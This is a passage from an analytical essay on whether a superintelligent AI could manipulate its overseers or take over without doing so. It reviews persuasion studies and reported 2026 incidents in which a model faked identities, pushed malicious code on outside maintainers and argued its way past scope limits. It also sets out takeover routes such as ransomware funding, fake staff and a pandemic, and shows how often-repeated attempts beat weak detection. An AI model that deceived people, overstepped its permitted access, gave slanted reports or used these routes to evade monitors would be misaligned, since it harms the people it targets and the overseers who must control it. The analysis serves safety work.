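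The quiz comes closer, since wrong answers cost people money and the AI persuaded them to give more wrong answers than the human persuaders did. But the human persuaders had a financial incentive rather than training, and they worked alone. The forecast is also ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two tasks. One is misleading people about how to serve their own interests, as happened in the quiz. The other, which is probably harder, is getting people to do what they know will hurt them. An AI system trying to escape would mostly need the first, because an engineer who believes a release is safe could approve it without being willing to cause a disaster.

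*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events are already proving the forecast wrong. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most of its debates against humans, as well as suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. The people in the debates again had nothing at stake. The deaths show how much may be at stake in such conversations, but they don't show how chatbots compare with trained humans, and it is hard to know what the chatbot caused in each case.

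The trials weaken the reasoning behind the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained humans were already close to the limit of persuasion, but the AI shifted people's policy opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. A defender of the forecast can point out that the AI's lead depended on speed, and that the trial did not let humans paste in prepared text. A canvasser with a good file of prepared answers is the kind of human with a simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and might close much of the gap.

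A proper test would need a target who knew they could lose something real, and a trained team on the human side. No ethics committee would allow a version with serious stakes, so the most relevant evidence may have to come from fraud and other crimes.

### Strong in the laboratory, modest outside it

Political campaigns and advertisers should be getting visibly better results by now if AI systems persuade better than professionals. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs of such improvement and finds none.

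Linch's estimate, mentioned earlier, is consistent with both facts because it rates mid-2026 systems above ordinary professionals in the laboratory but below them outside it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings …*, counts a wide range of skills as persuasion, including building relationships, deceiving people and starting movements, and a single text conversation tests few of them. The rating outside the laboratory is lower partly because industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work. Programmers adopted it much faster, as one would expect where AI does many of the tasks at a professional level. Linch calls the estimate fairly conservative and thinks most researchers who run such trials would rate the systems higher.

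Slow uptake is weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade. Companies may avoid using it for reputational or legal reasons, and an intelligence agency that used it would not announce it. Large effects in trials also might not appear elsewhere, because the trials paid people to read and answer long messages, and most people would not continue such a conversation with a stranger unpaid. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 14 percentage points, but only one person in fifty will have it. The average shift in the population is then less than 0.3 points, and most of that fades within months.

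This protects the public much better than it protects an AI company. Overseers read what the system writes as part of their job, so a system trying to persuade them would already have their attention, though they might not be as easy to persuade as strangers.

### From "better than experts" to "easily"

The trials best support the first of the manipulation assumption's three parts, that manipulation would take little time or money. The AI needed no practice with its targets and could hold any number of conversations at once, while the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The evidence is mixed on whether the AI would get caught, since people hardly noticed false claims about policy but did learn to distrust a quiz partner that kept misleading them. The trials give almost no support to the claim that manipulation would be reliable. Quiz takers got most questions right even when Claude was trying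 to deceive them about the answers.

An average shift in opinion does not show how much control an AI has over any one person. A shift of 14 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 14 points, or that one person in seven moved nearly the whole length of the scale while the rest stayed put. Either way, it measures opinions, not decisions, so it does not mean that 14% of people did what the AI wanted, or that any of them would have.

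How much a shift in opinion matters depends on where people start. Suppose overseers will approve a release only if their agreement with it is above 90, and their views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If the average overseer starts at 20, about one in 650,000 would approve. A shift of 14 points raises that to about one in 10,000, which is still negligible. If the average overseer starts at 80, the same shift raises the share who would approve from about 25% to about 60%. Persuasion of the strength measured so far is therefore most dangerous when a company is already inclined to approve the release.

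AI's measured persuasiveness has risen quickly, so it would also be a mistake to treat today's numbers as a ceiling. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's written messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts. A review that Tadepalli cites pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and also found rough parity. In experiments that ended in May 2026, AI was well ahead. Some of the change is due to the format, because conversations persuade more than single messages do, and some is due to better models.

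If the trend for model size continues, the ten doublings discussed earlier would add only about 5 pp, because they multiply effective compute about a thousandfold and each factor of ten adds 1.6 pp. A superintelligence only 5 pp more persuasive than today's chatbots would be no threat to a careful overseer. But the trend comes from models that are all well below human level at most things, and a change in training has already changed the result by most of that amount in seven months. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for a system that can model a particular person better than their friends can.

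The trials also left out most of what a real manipulator would use. The AI had one short conversation on an assigned topic. It could not draw on earlier conversations, speak aloud, do the person favours or approach them through a colleague. Hackenburg's team lists repeated conversations among the open questions, and a trial of those would test the manipulation assumption better than another contest with debaters. Months of contact would add little if the effect of each conversation mostly faded before the next, but if the effects built up, an assistant that someone talks to every working day could move them much further than 14 points.

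## Ask whether overseers are as easy to sway as strangers

The participants in the persuasion trials met the AI once, were paid to talk to it, and lost nothing by agreeing with it. An engineer who decides whether a new model may keep running differs from them in almost every respect. Some of these differences make the engineer harder to sway, and others make it easier.

| | Paid participant | Overseer | Likely effect on the overseer |
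|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | None | A job, and possibly far more | Harder to sway |
| Suspicion | Doesn't know if the partner is an AI | Knows it is an AI that may be misaligned | Harder |
| Expertise | Usually little | Knows the field | Harder, until the system knows far more |
| Colleagues | None | Can ask them | Harder, unless they all want the same thing |
| Records | Keeps none | Can consult logs | Harder, if the logs are accurate |
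| Length of contact | About 15 minutes | Months | Could go either way |
| Reliance on the AI | None outside the chat | Learns much of what the AI did from the AI | Easier |
| Outside pressure | None | The employer wants to release the product | Easier |

### What protects an overseer

An overseer's biggest protection is probably having time to check. The AI's lead in the trials seemed to depend on making claims faster than anyone could check them. An overseer can take an afternoon to look up the five claims that the decision depends on, and any false claim then counts against the system.

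Expertise protects overseers less as AI systems improve. If a superintelligence explains why a new training method is safe, even the best engineer may be in the position of a layperson listening to a physicist. Knowing the procedure loses less of its value. An accounts clerk can refuse to pay any invoice that lacks two signatures without understanding what the invoice is for.

Colleagues and records make it harder to keep a lie consistent. Someone deceiving a stranger has to keep one story straight for fifteen minutes. If a system tells ten engineers different things, any of 45 pairs might compare notes, and a log lets someone on Thursday read what the system told a colleague on Monday. These protections come from how the job is set up rather than from the person doing it, so an engineer working alone at night, with full authority and no log, loses most of them.

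### A reviewer who refused

The closest thing to a field test happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a practice network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to find the limit of what the models could do. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

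Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the practice network. Mythos 5 tried methods within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that malware planted in a particular project there would reach the machine. The project belonged to developers unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to their code and, pretending to be a human user, emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. An outside developer ran some of Mythos 5's other code in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then made another fake account to vouch for the change.

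A maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen this kind of social engineering aimed at real people.

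Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the incident, unlike the persuasion trials, is evidence that a model will sometimes try to manipulate people on its own initiative when it is stuck. The model's apparent aim was to finish the exercise, which is very different from seeking power.

The incident does not show that a model can manipulate its overseers, because the attempt failed and was aimed at an outsider. The overseers were AISI's staff, who found out when their security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The refusal is also weak evidence that reviewers are hard to fool, since even an attempt with a 50% chance of success fails half the time. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

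Other models behave similarly, though mostly less often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or less. Anthropic's newer models almost never did, but they suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

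Järviniemi and colleagues also found that what Mythos 5 said didn't always match what it did. They took its working notes from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model usually said, given enough of this evidence, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with the same notes, it kept attacking in every sample. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An overseer who asks a system whether a plan is acceptable may therefore get the right answer and still not know what the system will do.

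Editing the model's reasoning worked better early in the run. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, a similar edit made it stop in only 5% of replays. Anthropic suggests that something like momentum explains the difference.

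### When the system can try again

The maintainers resisted, but Mythos 5 kept pressing them until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A persuader needs much less skill if it can keep trying than if it has only one chance.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, there is a probability *d* that someone catches it and ends the contest. Otherwise the system tries again from the same position. Its overall chance of success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing unnoticed and succeeding later:

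*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Overseers catch half of failures | They catch 20% | They catch 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 93% |

A system that fails to manipulate its overseers 19 times out of 20 will probably still succeed eventually if they catch only 2% of its failures. The odds of eventual success equal the odds on a single attempt divided by *d*, the chance that overseers catch a failed attempt. Letting *d* fall from 20% to 2% therefore helps the system as much as raising its success rate per attempt from 5% to about 34%. Overseers have some control over *d*, even though they can't control how persuasive a superintelligence is.

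A suspicion counts towards *d* only if it reaches someone who can stop the system. The maintainers saw through Mythos 5 but could not switch it off. Likewise, if a tester finds a model's request odd and refuses it but tells nobody, the model can still ask someone else. A company that wants a high *d* needs staff to report strange requests, even those they refused, and must not punish false alarms.

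The formula assumes that the system can make unlimited attempts. With a limit of ten, the 72% falls to 37%. The formula also assumes that every success is final. If a waiting period let colleagues discover and reverse half of the bad approvals, the 72% would fall to 36%. Finally, the formula treats *p* as constant, but it would change as people grow warier after a strange approach and the system learns what didn't work.

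### Trust built by good work

A system spends most of its time with its overseers writing code, running tests and reporting the results, not trying to persuade them. Its reports are usually correct, so an engineer who checks every one in January might, after 400 accurate ones, check only one in twenty by June. A false report in June would then have a 95% chance of going unchecked, even if it were no more persuasive than the others.

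The engineer has reason to trust the system's routine reports, because 400 accurate reports are good evidence about those. They are much weaker evidence about the one report on which the system has a reason to lie. Engineers can protect themselves by choosing what to check based on how much harm a false report would do, and by never letting a system certify its own successor, even after a year of good work.

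A system can give a false report without planning to deceive anyone. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers also keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they say their evidence about its cause is indirect. An overseer who relies on such a system's reports will get a slanted picture even if the system isn't hiding anything.

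### Attachment and delusion

Months of contact can also make people fond of a system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that some people got a version eager to form a relationship and others got a cold, formal one. The warm version was 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Yet people's sadness at parting grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm version. The researchers classified 23% of people as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

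Boredom therefore doesn't reliably prevent attachment. The warm version also made people 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, though most still didn't. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so one-off persuasion trials would not have detected this.

These effects are modest, and the study did not test whether an attached person would break a rule for the AI. Conversations about personal and emotional matters also built more reliance than conversations about politics, and an engineer's conversations with an AI at work are probably more like the political ones. The most likely danger is that overseers will hesitate to shut down a system because they would miss it and half believe it can suffer.

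People can become attached to an AI quickly enough to matter even in a fast takeoff. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that people develop a relationship with a chatbot after about a week of regular use. A month-long takeoff would leave time for that, and if the takeoff lasted only a weekend, overseers might already be attached to an earlier version.

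Heavy use of AI companions may also weaken the protection that other people provide. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. The study cannot rule out other causes, and most of the original group did not return. Somewhat reassuringly, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

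In the worst reported cases, users have become convinced that a chatbot had awakened, or had revealed a historic discovery or mission to them, and have wrecked their lives over it. Kirk and colleagues mention mental-health crises among vulnerable users and lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. The people affected were probably more prone to mental illness than average, but nobody knows how many were mentally healthy beforehand.

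Such cases seem to be rare among all users, but a large organisation could still employ someone susceptible. If the rate were one person in 10,000, a company with 500 staff using the system would have about a 5% chance of employing at least one. However, the delusions don't show that a system can steer a particular person towards a particular act. In many of them, the chatbot seems mainly to have agreed with what the user was coming to believe.

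At least one chatbot has swayed a person who was testing it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer checking the company's chatbot LaMDA for biased language, became convinced that it was sentient and said so publicly. Google's reviewers looked at his evidence and disagreed, and the company suspended and later dismissed him. LaMDA swayed him even though it was far weaker than today's systems and showed no sign of trying to, but he could not persuade the company.

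### The person at the top

Lemoine had managers who could overrule him, but the head of an AI company may not. That strengthens the earlier argument that company leaders would be easy targets because they are optimistic about AI and fond of their own models. Leaders also gain the most from a release, and they can order staff to skip a safeguard.

In the best version of this argument, the system can manipulate the leader without changing his or her mind. Suppose it reports that the alignment problem is solved and recommends faster deployment. The leader hoped to hear this, and an honest system would report the same thing if it were true. Colleagues can't tell from the advice alone whether it is good news or manipulation, so they need evidence that did not come from the system.

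However, even if a leader is easily persuaded to release a product, it may be much harder to persuade them to deceive the board, hide a failed test or hand over the company's passwords. Leaders also depend on staff who can object, resign or talk to journalists. The argument makes a reckless release look likely, but it is far from showing that a superintelligence could reliably control the company.

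A more general reply is that people and institutions adapt to new tricks. Persuasion tends to provoke counter-persuasion, since whoever would lose from a decision has a reason to argue against it. AISI adapted quickly once it knew what had happened. It stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alarm and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

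But the same case shows that overseers can be slow to adapt. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th. That delay did not matter much here, but in a takeoff lasting weeks, overseers might have time to learn from only a few failures, and only if they notice and survive them.

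Counter-persuasion also requires someone who wants the opposite outcome. If the system promotes a release that the leader, the investors and most of the staff already want, each person who agrees makes it harder for the next to object. Rivals may not help, because the launch gives them a reason to hurry their own. People's ability to adapt is a good reason to doubt that one trick could work on everyone for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a single push could work over a few weeks, in a direction the company already wants to go.

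### AI systems as overseers

A company could try to avoid human weakness by using AI systems as overseers. They don't get tired, have no bonus that depends on the launch, and can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take a person more than 750 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

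An AI overseer can miss things for ordinary reasons. An AI agent that had earlier searched for transcripts with possible internet access missed some, including one of those four. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering material for METR's review.

Bad arguments can also mislead AI overseers. In a separate incident during Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged this, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A monitor that accepts such an excuse resembles a gatekeeper who loses the box game. However, Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the attack on the maintainer at once. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents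 and different safeguards, but AISI had switched the safeguards off, so its runs did not test them.

A weaker AI can sometimes detect what a stronger one is doing. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that at one point this model appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering or breaking into accounts. The summary then resumed. The refusal could help only if someone happened to read it, because the model was set up to summarise and not to raise alarms.

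The larger problem is that AI overseers may share a weakness. The same message may sway three copies of one model, so requiring all three to agree would add little protection. A misaligned system that gets a copy of the monitor could also practise on it, privately trying a million messages and sending only the one that works. Such practice would remove one of the main obstacles to learning manipulation during a fast takeoff.

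The overseer might also help the system it is watching, particularly if the same company trained both in the same way. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This shows that agents can start cooperating without anyone asking them to, although none of these agents was supposed to be watching the others.

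Combining different kinds of overseer helps most when they fail for different reasons. Traffic through Tor triggered the alarm that exposed Mythos 5. No argument could have prevented that, though a system that knew about the alarm could have avoided Tor. A human reviewer can provide a further check by reading the original logs, but anything that misled the AI overseer will probably also mislead a reviewer who reads only its summary.

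## Ask whether the danger survives without manipulation

Even if overseers were very hard to manipulate, a superintelligence might defeat humanity in some other way. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay by José Luis Ricón, asks whether an AI system could still do so without its most exotic abilities.

Ricón noticed that writers on AI risk had explained at length why a system might have bad goals, but had said little about how it would win. The explanations they did give tended to rely on advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or the power to convince anyone of anything. Ricón instead assumes a system that manipulates no better than the best human con artist, can improve itself only somewhat, and has no revolutionary science left to discover. It is still fast, remembers everything public perfectly, and can make plans too complex for people. Ricón compares it to the whole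 staff of Google, if they could share thoughts directly, forget nothing and think 100 times as fast.

Put together, his sketches of a takeover run roughly as follows:

1. The system gets money online, for instance through ransomware. In 2021 a Brazilian meat company paid attackers $11 million to get its American plants running again.
2. It uses a stolen identity to register a company, which online services allow without a meeting in person.
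3. It hires a chief of staff to appear wherever someone must, explaining that the founder is a reclusive engineer who inherited a fortune and wants to build robots.
4. It invents colleagues on the company's chat system, so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done.
5. Once the robots are good enough, they run the factory, and the system spreads production across several countries to avoid attention.
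6. It no longer needs people, so it can afford to attack them, perhaps with a plague.

Most of these steps involve lying to somebody, but human fraudsters already tell lies like these. The story needs only what was earlier called professional-level manipulation, far less than the manipulation assumption supposes. Ricón is "very optimistic" that people would refuse to release a system they knew to be dangerous, and has offered $1,000 to anyone who can convince him otherwise. He also thinks the question hardly matters, because a real system would pretend to be a human talking to someone online. In that case the overseers' suspicion would offer no protection, because the system would never approach them.

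Ricón assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the system the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so his essay addresses only whether such a system could win, not how likely anyone is to build one. He also doubts that anyone can design good robots without trial and error and experts on site. That work would take longer than a weekend, and any new employee might tell others about it.

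In 2022 he thought it extremely unlikely that ordinary training would produce a model that could tell training from real use and behave differently in each. This reassurance has held up poorly, because models now often identify a situation as a possible test.

### Hacking

Hacking needs less from people than any of the other routes. They only have to leave a flaw in their software and fail to notice the intruder. The credit bureau Equifax took more than two months to discover that hackers had got into data on 147 million people. The spyware Pegasus took over phones through an old image format that nobody had considered dangerous.

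Manipulation becomes relevant again when a computer has no network connection to attack. The Stuxnet malware, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, reached machines that were cut off from the internet by way of USB drives, which someone had to plug in. Nintil expects isolated computers to be breached only in familiar ways like this, including by tricking staff.

The break-ins of 2026 show that AI can begin to cause harm without persuading anyone. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies did not escape by persuading anyone. Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests while reasoning that the systems were simulated. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 began inventing people only after its technical methods had failed. In a lecture reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Paul Christiano said the agent "ran into humans as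 an obstacle". Its attempt at manipulation also failed, while several purely technical attacks that year succeeded.

But breaking into a company falls far short of taking over the world. These agents got past people at one of the levers in the earlier premise list, the network connection, for days or weeks. They did not control factories, power stations or armies, and people could still shut them down once they found out. The AISI and Anthropic agents were also trying to finish an exercise, whereas a system seeking power would have had to stay hidden and keep running while it gathered more.

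A superintelligence would need hardware to run on. GPT-3, a small model by today's standards, takes up about 350 gigabytes of memory, so Nintil argues that a powerful system could copy itself only to large data centres, which a handful of companies own and guard fairly well. Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay, replied that a system could seize much of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing. He also raised the possibility that armies will hand over parts of their forces to AI long before anyone builds a system with general human abilities. A hacker could then take control of weapons directly, without winning over any generals. This is probably the most worrying fast route that needs no manipulation, and it depends on how far armies automate.

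### Hiring people

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that a system without a body could achieve much. In a talk on Bostrom's book, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat for years, but his intelligence wouldn't help if the cat didn't want to go in. An AI system on a server would "have to talk to people to get what it wants", and it might understand people no better than people understand cats.

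MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an internet connection is enough, because a system can use it to trade shares, rent computers, email subordinates and hire freelancers. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay someone to put it there. MIRI adds that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a system can persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone.

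The reply is convincing about cats, but of its three methods, only hiring avoids manipulation, and only if the system doesn't need to hide who the employer is. Hiding that may not take much skill. The founder of OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project once worth more than a billion dollars, is known only as "Zeus". If people will give money to an anonymous founder, they will probably also work for an anonymous employer.

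A system might also recruit some people honestly. Holden Karnofsky suggests it could tell them that AI will probably end up in charge and will then treat its helpers better. If the promise is sincere, this is persuasion without manipulation, but anyone who hears the offer could report it.

### Hundreds of millions of AI workers

Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) doesn't require superintelligence. He considers what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as skilled humans but there were an enormous number of them.

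The number comes from how much more computing power it takes to train a system than to run it. Karnofsky's figures, as Nintil gives them, are about 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to buy more chips.

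On his blog Nintil, Ricón objects that this estimate counts operations but ignores memory. GPT-3 reportedly trained on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each. At 350 gigabytes a copy, those chips could hold only about 90 copies. This is a good objection to the headline number, but one copy can work on many tasks in parallel, so there could be far more than 90 workers. Ricón still agrees with Karnofsky's conclusion, because he thinks one very capable system would be dangerous enough.

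A more serious gap, which *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out, is that the argument assumes a huge population of AI systems can work together fluidly. Karnofsky openly makes this assumption in order to ask what would follow. Copies of one model might well cooperate, as some of the agents in AISI's tests did when they reused one another's accounts, but systems that rival companies trained for different purposes have less reason to.

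The workers would also be running on other people's computers. Karnofsky grants that the off switch makes things harder for them, and thinks they would need a "headquarters" of servers and property that nobody will shut down. They could recruit or threaten people into renting these, which would again depend on manipulation. Or they could exploit security holes in their own company's servers and make it look as if they were working hard for the company, which would take hacking and false reports but wouldn't require talking anyone into anything.

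Most of the systems would behave well until they had a headquarters, like people waiting for the right moment to start a revolution. So even this version requires the systems to hide their aims, which takes the least persuasive skill of the jobs discussed earlier.

### New technology

Nintil quotes a 2022 scenario that Yudkowsky presented as the simplest way he could describe for a superintelligence to kill everyone. The system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then "bribes/persuades some human", who doesn't realise the request comes from an AI, into mixing the proteins, which assemble into the first stage of a microscopic factory. From there the system can build anything.

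This story mentions manipulation in only one verb, so it is easy to miss. If a helper really only has to spend an hour mixing something for a stranger, ordinary fraud may be enough. But Nintil notes that molecular biology is finicky, that the helper would need some experience with it, and that companies that make DNA already screen their orders. Someone with the right experience is also more likely to ask what the mixture is for.

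How much manipulation this route needs therefore depends on how much experimenting it needs. Some critics argue that no intelligence, however great, can calculate the behaviour of complicated molecules exactly, so even a superintelligence would have to work by trial and error. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives Yudkowsky and Soares's answer that a superintelligence would use better simulations, extract more from existing data, design in wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time, but doubts that self-replicating factories would be easy to build, especially for a system only moderately better than humans.

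A system that needs a thousand experiments has to keep a laboratory's staff working for months without learning or wondering what the work is for, while one that needs a single experiment only has to fool one person for an afternoon. A slow scientific route therefore requires a much stronger assumption about manipulation than a quick one, unless robots do the laboratory work.

### Handing over decisions

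People may also give AI systems control voluntarily. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system plan its routes, and a year later lets it set prices and negotiate with ports, because each step saves money. After five years nobody on the staff can do these jobs, and switching the system off would stop the ships. Karnofsky expects something similar across the economy, with AI systems taking part in high-level decisions and perhaps operating robots and military drones.

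At this stage, the route only requires people to keep doing what is profitable. Manipulation becomes useful when they try to take back control. In another lecture, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano described a government trying to shut down a dangerous system. The system could recruit human allies, set people with different interests against one another and spread confusion. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from AI, from a government abusing AI or from technology companies. Because the public already distrusts all three, the system could confuse people without being exceptionally good at manipulation.

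This route has the weakest link to foom, since it takes years and its steps are mostly visible. A company that cannot do without its AI system has a serious problem, but the system has not yet taken over. It gains power only if it has goals of its own and can act on them.

### Christiano's warning

The best-known recent warning of an AI takeover, from Christiano's November 2026 lectures in Toronto, does not start from manipulation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and that a person would have as little success trying to stop them as trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

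In the interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. A steady 10% a year would add up to only about 27% over three years. The coin-flip estimate is higher partly because it assumes maximum speed and partly because he expects much of the risk to come later.

His reasoning starts with training. Field says that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the lectures, now call Christiano's method of training on human feedback a temporary band-aid. The method gives a system a reason to get a high score, which is different from a reason to help people. As systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading.

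An example shows how this could lead to a takeover. Suppose a company trains a system to run a warehouse and scores it on the losses it reports. While the system is weak, running the warehouse well is the best way to get a good score. A stronger system learns that it can score better by altering the stock records. A still stronger one predicts that auditors might correct the records and lower its score, so it has a reason to lock them out. To do that, it needs only to act faster and in more places than they can check, and it can do so without hating or manipulating them.

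Christiano also explains why people might fail to stop such a system even if they saw the danger. He told Patel that security at the leading AI companies is too weak to keep a powerful system from leaking or being stolen. If a rival country stole it, the original developer might feel unable to slow down, even while its own models were getting out of control. Fear of the rival would then keep the system running, without the system having to manipulate anyone.

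These are one expert's judgements, and the coin-flip estimate did not come from a model. There is strong evidence that systems game their scores, but much weaker evidence that such systems would end up in control of everything, since people who notice the cheating may still defeat them.

### Does intelligence bring overwhelming power?

All these routes assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would win a contest with people who start with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that intelligence gives that much of an advantage. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people built up and from a society that lets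 him use it. Similarly, the Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

Grace also finds that greater intelligence gives people surprisingly little advantage within one society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An AI system might be cleverer than all of them and still have no property, vote or salary, and face suspicion everywhere.

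This argument is strong when applied to one system that is somewhat smarter than a person, but weaker when applied to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of workers, who would be a society of their own. Grace grants that AI systems would probably absorb information and coordinate better than humans do, and that systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how the argument could show it to be overwhelmingly likely.

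In one of the futures she describes, lack of rights and general distrust keep AI systems from gaining much power, but the systems are very persuasive speakers. The remaining danger is that they could persuade people to give them power by movingly claiming to be an oppressed minority who suffer. If critics are right that intelligence alone does not bring power, a system has to get its power from people, so its skill at persuading them matters more.

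Cegłowski has a more physical example. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce the emu population, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the side that adapts better, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. The emu example also offers little reassurance, because the emus survived in a country that humans still control. People who held out in the same way after a takeover would still have lost control.

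Some critics focus more on what happens before any system is strong enough to win. They argue that a rogue system that attacks while it is weak will fail, and its failure will teach people what to guard against. It may attack early anyway, because if it waits, someone may build a stronger system with different goals. If each failure makes winning harder faster than the next system's abilities grow, no system ever becomes strong enough to win. Defenders of the foom view answer that as long as the world survives, somebody will build a stronger system.

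Speed matters so much here because the outcome depends on the two rates. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* argues that several years of roughly human-level AI would greatly complicate the case for takeover, because the first superhuman system would enter a world already full of AIs nearly as capable. Foom would remove most of those years.

Kraus finds similar gaps in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, a fictional AI system that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over. People could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Researchers could have reacted when it began thinking in a language they couldn't read. Its makers could have guarded its files better, and cheap language models could have read its memory and emails for signs of malice. Billions of other AI agents might also have opposed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not be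 able to steer those agents either, and that the agents could side with one another.

In the story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. In the real break-ins of 2026, outsiders did learn that AI agents were responsible, but only after weeks or months.

### "It needs only one working route"

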